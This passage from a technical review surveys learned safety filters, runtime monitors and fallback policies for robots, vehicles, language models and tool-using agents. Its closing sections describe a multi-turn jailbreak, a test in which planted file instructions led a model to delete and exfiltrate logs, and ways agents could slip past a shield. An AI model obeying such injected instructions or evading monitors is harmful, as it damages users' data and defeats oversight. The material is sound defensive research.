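The arm can therefore practise in the world model without spilling real liquid. But the value can only be as accurate as the latent state allows. If the compression discards the level of the liquid, a full cup and a half-full one look identical, and the filter must either treat both as full or sometimes allow a spill. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to use the failure labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's own training, or training a separate encoder for safety. Only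 the last two can preserve a detail that the original compression would have lost.

### How often the filters fail

Three papers tested how widely learned filters can be applied. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots in simulation. The filter had to prevent collisions when a planner proposed movements that ignored an added obstacle, including on a robot absent from the filter's training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gave a filter its failure set in words, such as "avoid the milk box". *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot hand that moved objects between its fingers without dropping them.

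| Test | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robots seen in training | 64.1% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 23.7% |
| Two-armed robot not seen in training | 64.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% |
| Spoken-style rule, moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Spoken-style rule, wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |
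| Robot hand, motion capture | 1.3% | 0.3% | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Robot hand, depth camera | 7.3% | 3.8% | 71.8% | 66.7% |

The rates for the hand are per goal and the others are per episode, so the hand's rates can't be compared with those in other rows. All the filters reduced failures on average, but most still allowed far too many failures for use around people.

The averages for the two-armed robots don't show that the filter failed to transfer to one unfamiliar robot, where it raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. On another, which had seven joints per arm when every robot in training had six, it lowered the rate from 66.0% to 60.4%. The discount factor was 0.9 with 25 decisions a second, so a collision one second ahead has a weight of only about 7% in the value function, which may leave the filter little time to react.

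The language filter responded to its instructions. In separate block-moving tests, the robot touched the named obstacle in 26% of runs and an object that the rule didn't mention in 74%. With unfamiliar objects the figures were 52% and 60%, a much smaller gap. The researchers also asked eleven vision-language models to label failures from images. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of them, and two models detected none. The experiments therefore took their margins from the simulator. A filter trained on these models' labels would learn that many failures are safe, though newer models may label better.

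The hand's filter has no reachability value function. It adds a correction to each action, and the reward for each step until the object falls is smaller for larger corrections. In 1,200 goals per configuration, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 with motion capture and from 88 to 46 with a depth camera. A slippery wineglass accounted for 40 of those 46. In Chuang and colleagues' simulations with a rubber duck, the filter reached 91% of goals, compared with 82% for the best-matched reachability filter at nearly the same drop rate.

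A value function for a dry road is wrong on a wet one. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds tyre friction and track shape to the network's inputs. The filter uses measurements of the vehicle's motion, not camera images. In simulation, a network trained only for a friction coefficient of 0.92 failed in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6. The network with the added inputs had no failures at any of six values from 0.4 to 2.0, even on unfamiliar tracks, provided it received the correct friction.

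With a true friction of 0.92, 40% of trials failed when the estimate was 0.20 too low, and 43% failed when it was 0.20 too high. Assuming the lowest friction doesn't protect against a range of frictions in a corner because, unlike in straight-line braking, no single value is always the worst case. A filter that corrects too gently for the real grip can itself take the car off the track.

Sahin and colleagues also put the filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands while the car was moving, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the boundaries in every session. They tested the filter with incorrect friction estimates too, but only within the range where the simulation had shown no failures.

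### What sampled runs can certify

None of these value functions guarantees that a state is safe. The induction behind a safety filter must hold at every state with V ≥ 0, but training only makes errors small on average over the sampled states. One state with a large error is enough to invalidate the induction, and a policy that gets more reward near the boundary may find that state and keep returning to it.

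The simplest repair is to test the fallback policy. An engineer fixes a threshold, draws N starting states whose learned value exceeds it, and runs the fallback policy from each. If no run fails, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where

(1 − ε)ᴺ = β

With 3,000 successful runs, ε is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. If three of the runs fail, the bound rises to about 0.26%.

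This calculation is invalid if the engineer picks the threshold after seeing the failures, but *scenario optimisation* allows for that choice. For example, the engineer can draw 3,000 states of every kind, run the fallback policy from each, and set the threshold at the highest learned value among the runs that failed. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of states drawn in the same way both exceed this threshold and lead to failure. This percentage is a share of all states, so if only a tenth of them exceed the threshold, the failure rate among the states the filter accepts could be as high as 1%.

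*Conformal prediction* instead bounds the error of a single new prediction. It needs calibration cases that are exchangeable with the new case, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*). With 99 calibration errors, the next error is at most the 95th smallest with at least 95% probability. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give worse coverage. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies the idea to the prediction errors of a latent world model and plans so that the robot stays safe for every error in the resulting set. If the set covers each separate prediction with 99% probability, the probability that it covers every prediction in a 50-step plan is, in general, only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

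All these figures hold only for the distribution of cases that the engineer sampled, which may differ from the distribution in use. A switch hands over control when the learned value is close to the threshold, and a uniform sample contains few such states. The engineer can sample actual handovers, but must repeat the test whenever the task policy changes. The runs also need a disturbance, and if a learned adversary supplies it, the result bounds the failure rate only against that adversary. A stronger one may exist. If the runs take place in a simulator, the certificate applies only to the simulator. Sahin and colleagues, whose network covers a continuous range of frictions and tracks, point out that such guarantees usually apply to one fixed set of dynamics and constraints, and they describe their own value function as uncertified.

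### Thresholds that adapt during use

Huriot and colleagues avoid the need for a representative sample by adjusting the threshold while the robot runs. At each step, the filter predicts how safe the proposed action is. After the next image arrives, it computes an updated value and records how much the prediction overestimated safety. It then requires an extra margin large enough to cover most past overestimates.

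How many is "most" depends on recent misses, meaning steps on which the shortfall exceeded the margin. Let α be the permitted share of misses and αₜ the share that the margin currently aims for. The rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each accurate step raises it by 0.01. One miss in five therefore leaves it unchanged, and more frequent misses push the margin up until the filter stops trusting the task policy altogether.

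By the theorem, the long-run share of misses is at most α for any distribution of images, however it changes. The bound is looser over a finite run. If αₜ starts at 0.2, these settings allow up to 21.7% misses over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100. The bound limits only the average over the whole run, so misses can still cluster in the few seconds when the robot is near an obstacle.

In a driving simulation that used camera images, the learned value was negative on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with an adaptive threshold at α = 0.2. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached, from about 5.9 per run to 1.2.

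Those counts refer to the learned value, not to collisions. The theorem likewise bounds only how often the learned value falls below its predicted lower limit. It doesn't certify that the fallback policy is safe or that a positive value means the car can avoid a crash. If the latent state omits an obstacle, the predicted and updated values can match until the collision, so the threshold won't change.

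## Detecting model failure and falling back

A safety filter's guarantee no longer holds when conditions leave the range its designer allowed for, and the filter may give no sign of this. A *runtime monitor* separately checks, while the system runs, whether the model or the learned policy still applies. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues found that the combination of such a monitor with a conservative fallback policy was missing.

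Falling back works only if the alarm comes early enough, the fallback can still succeed at that moment, and the fallback doesn't depend on whatever has failed. The braking car's filter, designed for brakes that always provide 4 metres per second squared of deceleration, lets a car at 20 metres per second come within 50 metres of the wall. If ice limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. Full braking was the right action, but it began too late because the filter calculated the braking point from the failed model.

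If the monitor detects the ice 80 metres from the wall, it is too late. The car has 30 metres to spare by the filter's calculation, but it would still hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even if it braked immediately. It needs 100 metres to stop on the ice, and a half-second delay in detection adds another 10, so the first evidence of ice has to arrive at least 110 metres from the wall.

A model may be wrong without producing any evidence that a monitor can detect. A car holding its speed moves the same way on ice as on a dry road, so a monitor that compares predicted with actual motion can't detect the ice until the car brakes. The car could test its brakes for half a second when it is 120 metres from where it must stop. If they grip, it can drive on to the dry-road limit of 50 metres, and if they slip, it still has about 110 metres to stop. But this plan assumes that no surface is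 worse than ice. If the car could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres. The monitor means the car doesn't have to treat every road as icy, but the designer still needs a bound on how slippery the road can get.

### Novelty detection for a fast robot

A year after the proposal, Richter and Roy (2017) presented an early version of the combination in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Their robot navigates with a neural network in familiar surroundings and reverts to a cautious policy in unfamiliar ones. To tell them apart, it uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on corridors reconstructs a new corridor well and a forest badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates a novel image.

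In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than the cautious policy. In unfamiliar ones, it drove cautiously and collected training data, so that more places became familiar. Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, adds that the robot can start with no training at all, in which case every environment is novel at first.

The cautious policy doesn't use the network's predictions, so it can still work when they are wrong, but it may not take over in time. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot going 50% faster needs 2.25 times as far to stop. If the robot turns a corner into an unfamiliar hall, the cautious policy takes over at a higher speed than it would have reached on its own.

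Reconstruction error can also rise because of image details that don't matter for control. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the method worked well for a model race car in a hallway, but argues that it won't carry over to complex outdoor images. An unusual cloud or the colour of a shop sign can raise the error, even though it should not affect steering. The paper proposes looking for novelty only in the parts of the image that the driving network relies on. Neither approach can detect a slippery floor that looks like a dry one.

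### Checking the disturbance bound in flight

A monitor can check the dynamics instead of the images. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats any acceleration its model doesn't explain as a state-dependent disturbance. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate this disturbance from flight data. The range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability at each state is then used as the disturbance bound in a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation.

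Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, which is too slow to respond to a sudden change. Between recalculations, the system updates only the Gaussian process and computes the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the old bound. When that probability falls below a threshold, the system switches to the safe policy, even if the state is far from the edge of the safe set. For example, suppose the old estimate of the disturbance was 0, with a 95% probability that it lay between −1 and 1. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 without changing its spread, that probability drops to about 65%.

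Fisac and colleagues tested the check on quadcopters that had to stay between the floor and a 2.8-metre ceiling while learning to follow a changing target height. In one flight, the quadcopter computed a new bound from only 10 seconds of data. The bound was inaccurate, which made the safe set too large. The check detected disturbances close to the edge of the bound and kept the quadcopter away from the floor until a second calculation, using 20 seconds of data, gave a better set.

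In another test, the researchers switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. Its airflow was strongest near the floor, and the designers' bound of 2 metres per second squared in either direction had not allowed for it. The quadcopter hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but when the check was used, it withdrew from the affected region and stayed out. The published comparison shows only one flight of each kind, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of its reliability.

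The weakness of this fallback is that the safe action still comes from the model in doubt. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe policy keeps the value V from falling at the current state with at least the computed probability. At 65%, that guarantee is weak. It also covers only the present moment, and V itself depends on the old bound. The fan test was an easy case because the safe action near the floor is to climb, which was right with or without the fan and took the quadcopter back to where the model was accurate. With a damaged rotor, the model would have been wrong at every height, so climbing would not have restored its accuracy.

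They also have a stronger criterion, which doesn't need the bound to be right everywhere. If the bound holds at every state where V = 5, the safe policy can keep a system that starts at V = 10 from crossing the V = 5 contour, however wrong the model is elsewhere. But the probability that the bound holds along a whole contour is hard to compute. Their numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once, so the flights used the local check.

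### Keeping the fallback available

A drone that loses its vision over a busy road has no safe place to land, even if a monitor detects the failure immediately. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) makes the drone plan for such a failure in advance. The paper defines a *recovery set* of states in which the system can stay safe without its learned perception. For example, a drone that has landed in a field doesn't need an obstacle detector.

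At every step, the planner looks for two plans that begin with the same action. One pursues the task, and the other is a fallback that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that would still work if perception failed. Because the plans share their first action, the drone never takes an action that would leave it without a fallback. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone follows the fallback plan from the previous step, since its current position estimate may already be wrong.

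In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down, kept a landing on the near side possible, and crossed once it had a plan for landing on the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after vision failed, the drone came down on the road. In a second simulation, the drone's vision failed as it was about to land, and the fallback was to fly up into open space. With a planner that assumed perception would always work, the drone crashed. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect failure monitor, so they tested only the fallback.

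Sinha and colleagues tested a real monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, but in the tests visibility could deteriorate partway through a run. An estimate off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees counted as a fault. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

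The monitor's alarm threshold was set with 100 runs and tested on 900 more. The share of faults that the monitor missed stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and it raised almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that ended in an alarm, it would have left the runway without the fallback.

The probability of missing a fault is at most

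δ + 1/(n + 1) + Δ

Here δ is the designer's setting and n is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. Δ is the largest difference between any event's probability under calibration conditions and its probability under deployment conditions, measured at the time of the fault. With δ = 0.03, n = 49 and no change in conditions (Δ = 0), the limit is 5%. If Δ is 0.3, the limit is 35%. Sinha and colleagues say that Δ cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

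The guarantee therefore covers weather that the neural network had not seen before but that the designers had sampled for calibration. The designers also needed examples of failure, because with fewer than 20 recorded faults, the method can guarantee a 5% limit on missed faults only by always raising the alarm.

The fallback also relies on a model, which assumes that disturbances stay within a known bound and that the remaining sensors are accurate. Rain that obscures a camera's view can also make a runway slippery, and a stopping plan computed for a dry runway would then fail in the same way as the car's.

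### Predicting failures of the whole system

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) used reachability analysis to decide which images should trigger an alarm, since a perception error is dangerous only if it leads to an accident. They studied a similar taxiing task with a fixed vision controller. They used a neural value function to find the states from which this controller would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds, at three times of day and in two cloud conditions. They labelled every simulated image from these states as a failure and trained a classifier to recognise those images.

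The analysis found failures that a simpler monitor would have missed. From one position, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night, because in daylight the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line. The researchers also trained five copies of the network from different starting weights and tried using disagreement between them as an alarm. This alarm missed some dangerous states because the copies agreed on a wrong answer, and it went off in some harmless ones.

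The classifier learned from 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night. Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated its threshold to detect 99.5% of failure images in those conditions, then tested it in the evening, including on two runways it had never seen. These are the results for the new runways in clear weather:

| Runway | Threshold | Failure images detected | All images classified correctly |
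|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | Standard | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Newark | Calibrated on familiar conditions | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| Newark | Recalibrated with test images | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| San Francisco | Standard | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| San Francisco | Calibrated on familiar conditions | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| San Francisco | Recalibrated with test images | 99.9% | 67.0% |

The detection rate at Newark fell short of 99.5% because the guarantee requires test images that resemble the calibration images. Recalibrating with some images from the test conditions raised the average over all five runways to 99.5%. At San Francisco the classifier missed almost no failures, but it misclassified a third of all images, nearly always by raising a false alarm. It also did poorly on failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

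One of the tested fallbacks slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each image that triggers an alarm. Together with the classifier, it cut the dangerous share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%. More than half of the dangerous states remained dangerous, probably in part because the fallback brakes so gently. At 25 images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every image triggered an alarm. Harder braking would prevent more failures when the alarm comes late, but it would also make the many false alarms more disruptive.

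### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

An alarm raised after something unfamiliar has happened may come too late for any fallback to work. UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set so that the filter steers the system away from them in advance.

It builds on latent safety filters, which learn their value function and fallback policy inside a world model. Such a policy can exploit the world model's mistakes. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a car heads into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will next be somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the region is harmless.

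UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Let u be their disagreement, not counting the randomness that each network itself predicts. The safety margin becomes

min{ h(z), κ(ε − u) }

where h(z) is the ordinary margin in latent state z, ε is a threshold and κ sets the scale. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The usual recursion then produces a fallback policy that tries to avoid both.

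In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with ordinary randomness counted as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

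The last row shows why a filter should separate ignorance from chance. A filter that avoids every unpredictable movement has slightly fewer failures but often doesn't finish the task. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the filter based only on recorded failures, and one in five of its attempts still failed. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

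Huriot and colleagues object that this approach can be too conservative because it keeps a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe. It also assumes that the robot starts somewhere familiar and that no unknown disturbance appears. If someone bumps the arm into an unfamiliar position, the fallback policy has to rely on predictions that UNISafe classifies as unreliable.

### When the model is confidently wrong

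Disagreement among the networks reveals a lack of data, but not a mistake they all share. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a simulated car that has to avoid obstacles. The world model was trained on 1,500 drives on an ordinary surface, and the test adds a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low in that zone. UNISafe and Huriot and colleagues' adaptive threshold both responded too little, and the car crashed.

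After each step, the paper's own filter measures the world model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest value of V in that ball. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the fallback policy took over early enough to steer clear.

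V and the fallback policy still come from the model without the slippery zone. The ball allows for an error in the next prediction, but the car will also be faster than predicted at every later step. At the same turning rate, its turning circle is 1.5 times as wide as that model predicts. The extra caution made up for this in the test, but the accompanying theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Those runs determine a cap on the radius, so a change worse than anything in them can cause errors too large for the ball to cover.

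Another successor trains the fallback policy to handle such errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's penalty for unfamiliar predictions and adds a learned adversary that shifts each predicted state, much like the disturbance in a reachability calculation. The adversary can change only the random part of the prediction, so the policy is not trained on errors in the deterministic part.

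### False alarms, missed alarms and new conditions

A monitor that always raises the alarm never misses a failure, and one that never does so has no false alarms. Small changes to a threshold between these extremes can matter a great deal. Seo and colleagues varied UNISafe's threshold in a car simulation where the training data contained no failures at all:

| Threshold ε | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
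|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

The right balance between missed faults and false alarms depends on how common faults are and how much the fallback disrupts the task. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a real fault, and a monitor detects 95% of faults but also raises an alarm on 5% of normal runs. About 98% of its alarms are then false. This may be acceptable if the fallback is brief, as with Chakraborty and colleagues' aircraft, which slows down only until the images look safe again. Sinha and colleagues' method has no way to resume the task after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the run.

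Designers usually have many recordings of normal runs and few of failures, so they often calibrate only the false alarm rate. Conformal prediction, applied to the highest anomaly score in each normal run, gives a threshold at which a new run of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. But a monitor that raised an alarm on a random 5% of runs would have the same guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that, without failure data or assumptions about the new conditions, this kind of calibration cannot guarantee that a monitor detects failures. It also cannot limit false alarms on unfamiliar runs that go well. The detection rate therefore has to be measured in experiments.

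Even the false alarm guarantee can stop holding when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a monitor for two-armed robots using only normal runs, and warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or changes in how people operate the robot can make the real error rates differ from the calibrated ones. Designers can recalibrate the monitor, but they first have to detect the change.

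A threshold calibrated on recordings of the event that the monitor should detect can limit missed alarms instead. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) finds the moment in each calibration run at which the event was hardest to recognise and sets the threshold to cover most of these moments. With the chosen probability, the monitor then detects the event at every moment it occurs in a new run. This again holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

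An alarm can also be correct but late. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves the fallback less time to act. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore reports both its monitor's accuracy and how long it takes to raise an alarm, over a range of thresholds. The paper calibrates the monitor on successful runs of known tasks and acknowledges that the false alarm guarantee is only approximate for new tasks.

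Designers can also try to anticipate the new conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a failure monitor for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and includes runs in which the images and instructions were deliberately altered. This improved failure detection under changed conditions, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. It doesn't restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes, and detection may still get worse when a change is unlike any in those runs. For example, a monitor calibrated for dim light and reworded instructions may miss a failure when the gripper begins to slip.

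## Applying the methods to language models and software agents

Robots that follow written instructions already have a language model in the control loop. If the model only proposes commands, an ordinary safety filter can check them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes barrier filters that adjust such commands before they reach the motors. The state still consists of positions and speeds, so the theory applies unchanged. A chatbot or shopping agent has no position or speed, so its designer has to define the state another way.

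### A conversation as a controlled system

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats the exchange between a person and an AI system as a game of the kind that reachability analysis solves. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests heating it in a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The harm comes later than the action that caused it, as when a car accelerates towards stopped traffic. A filter that predicts the consequences of the advice would change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

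| Role | Braking car | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Its internal summary of the interaction so far |
| Action | Braking rate | The next message or online operation |
| Disturbance | Slippery road | What the person does next, within a predicted range |
| Failure set | Hitting the wall | Violation of a critical need, such as injury or financial ruin |
| Fallback | Full braking | A policy that only tries to avoid failure |

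Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 to book a flight and a room. The state is the money left and the bookings made. The disturbance is the price of the room, which could be anything from $250 to $400 by the time the agent books it. Failure means holding a non-refundable ticket with too little money left for a room.

The agent proposes to buy such a ticket for $700. A check on this purchase alone would allow it, because it is within the budget. But it would leave only $300, which may be $100 too little, so a safety filter blocks it. The fallback can then reserve a room for $280 with free cancellation before buying the ticket, which leaves $20. If the fare has meanwhile risen above $720, the fallback cancels the room and the user loses nothing.

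Bajcsy and Fisac prove the usual filter guarantee for this setting, but they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future because a learned model's uncertainty is so hard to bound.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models block text that they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. They built their guardrail, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a language model with a billion parameters using the discounted safety recursion. The safety margin depends on the outcome, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, not on the wording of the agent's output.

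In the main test, the agent read a description of a simulated road and chose to steer left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive by itself:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety policy with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
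| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard's weak point was its monitor, which flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover.

They also used ReGuard to override other language models, and compared it with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a good recovery policy hardly increased the number of safe arrivals, because a crash was often unavoidable by the time the monitor raised an alarm.

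In a shopping test, the cart was over a $50 budget and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard got under the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without extra training. Eight carts are too few to draw firm conclusions from either comparison.

In the last test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how persuasive the advice was, not whether ReGuard could work out what to advise.

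These methods need a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Pandya and colleagues note that many software tasks don't have one, and that each guardrail covers only one fixed definition of failure.

### Filtering a dialogue

An attacker can lead a chatbot to a harmful answer through a series of questions that each look harmless, for example by moving from heist films to a plan for a robbery. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes a barrier function trained to stop this drift. A neural network summarises the conversation as 768 numbers and updates them after every turn. A second network predicts how a judge would score the reply to the next message. A filter blocks the message if an unsafe score is more likely than every safe score, or nearly as likely as the most likely safe one.

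The training conversations came from three kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4o as the judge. The filter also reduced attack success on other models. On GPT-4o, it lowered the success rates of the three attacks from 56.5%–72.5% to 3.5%–32.5%. Even at 3.5%, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

The filter lowered the helpfulness of GPT-4o's conversations from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10. The same setting lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a general-knowledge test much more, from 66% to 47%, because the filter also blocked unfamiliar but harmless questions. A version of the filter trained without two of the attacks still reduced their success rate on Llama 3 8B from just over 40% to between 15% and 17.5%, so it had learned something more general than the attacks it was trained on.

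Other researchers apply barrier functions inside the language model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) adjusts the model's hidden states to keep them within a learned safe region. Replacing the region's curved boundaries with flat ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output. The paper leaves frontier models to future work. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter keeps a set distance from a toxicity classifier's boundary, and simulate it on a small transformer. The distance protects against small errors, but not against harmful text that the classifier places far inside the safe region.

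### A certificate for tool calls

Many software agents act through *tool calls*, such as reading, writing or deleting a file. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) computes a shield for such agents. An engineer picks a few yes-or-no facts as the state, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. The method estimates from logs how often each call leads to each next state, and surrounds the estimates with the L1 balls that robust MDPs use. It then finds the highest probability of irreversible harm within the task, over all models in those balls and all agents that use only permitted calls. It withdraws permissions until this probability is below the designer's limit. The HALT call, which hands the task to a person, always remains available.

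Since the bound covers the worst possible agent, an operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

In the main test, an agent had to get confirmation and then change a production file. The logs contained 4,000 runs by a scripted agent that never did harm. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as exact therefore found no risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent did harm every time. When a call was missing from the logs, the robust shield treated every outcome on the engineer's list as possible. It forbade about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary could do no harm. A rule against any combination with fewer than ten observations was just as safe but forbade 80% of the combinations.

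Baheri and Wei then tested this shield with the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each, running each of these seven agents 150 times. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the largest model, at its more predictable setting, followed the instruction in 31 of the 39. With the shield, no agent did any harm in 1,050 runs, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The largest model completed as many tasks as before. The middle model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the shield blocked its premature attempt to change permissions and prompted it again, and the model then went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

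Current agents are far more capable than these models. The bound also applies to them, but they are more likely to find a way to cause harm that the engineer's facts leave out, such as writing a script that deletes the logs when someone else runs it.

### Which premises carry over

Even a complete transcript often doesn't capture the full state of a conversation, because whether harm follows can depend on something outside it, such as what the bowl is made of. A short list of facts can also omit something that matters. Baheri and Wei's proof requires that, given the listed facts and the call, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to what happens next. They tested this by checking whether the previous state still affected the outcome. The test found no problem with the full list, but when they removed the fact about confirmation, it found a problem in four of seven cases. They note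 that such a test can show that a list is inadequate but can't prove that it is sufficient. The effects of small omissions can also add up over many steps. If the rest of the transcript can shift one percentage point of probability per step, the bound for a ten-step task rises by up to 10 points, twice the total risk they allowed.

Bounding the disturbance is even harder. An engineer can measure how slippery roads get, but a chatbot's user can type anything. If the designer allows for every possible reaction, the chatbot may have to stay silent to be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a learned model to predict a range of plausible behaviour, which might exclude people who knowingly do something dangerous. The guarantee then depends on that prediction. Hu and colleagues' theorem requires safety against the worst message at every turn, and in training they assume that this message is among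 the known attacks. The proof therefore doesn't cover a new and more effective attack.

A spending limit or a list of files to protect is easy to define as a failure set, but harm in general is not. A chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone, so Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem covers only the failures that the AI system infers. They would base the definition of failure on designers' rules, the common sense in language models, and users' explicit feedback and behaviour. Tabbara and colleagues contrast their own filter with a robot navigation system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in which a language model turns free-form instructions into constraints for a predictive filter. This makes rules easier to state, but if the language model mistranslates an instruction, the filter will enforce the wrong rule.

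The fallback has to be safe whenever the filter needs it. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe. That is reasonable for an agent that has only read some files, but not for one that has moved half of a customer database. In the travel example, doing nothing is safe until the agent buys the ticket. A chatbot can decline to answer at any turn, so Hu and colleagues' filter needs no recovery manoeuvre, though it can't take back what the chatbot has already revealed. Software designers can often make a step reversible, for example by keeping a backup, which is an advantage over cars.

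### Staying close to a trusted policy

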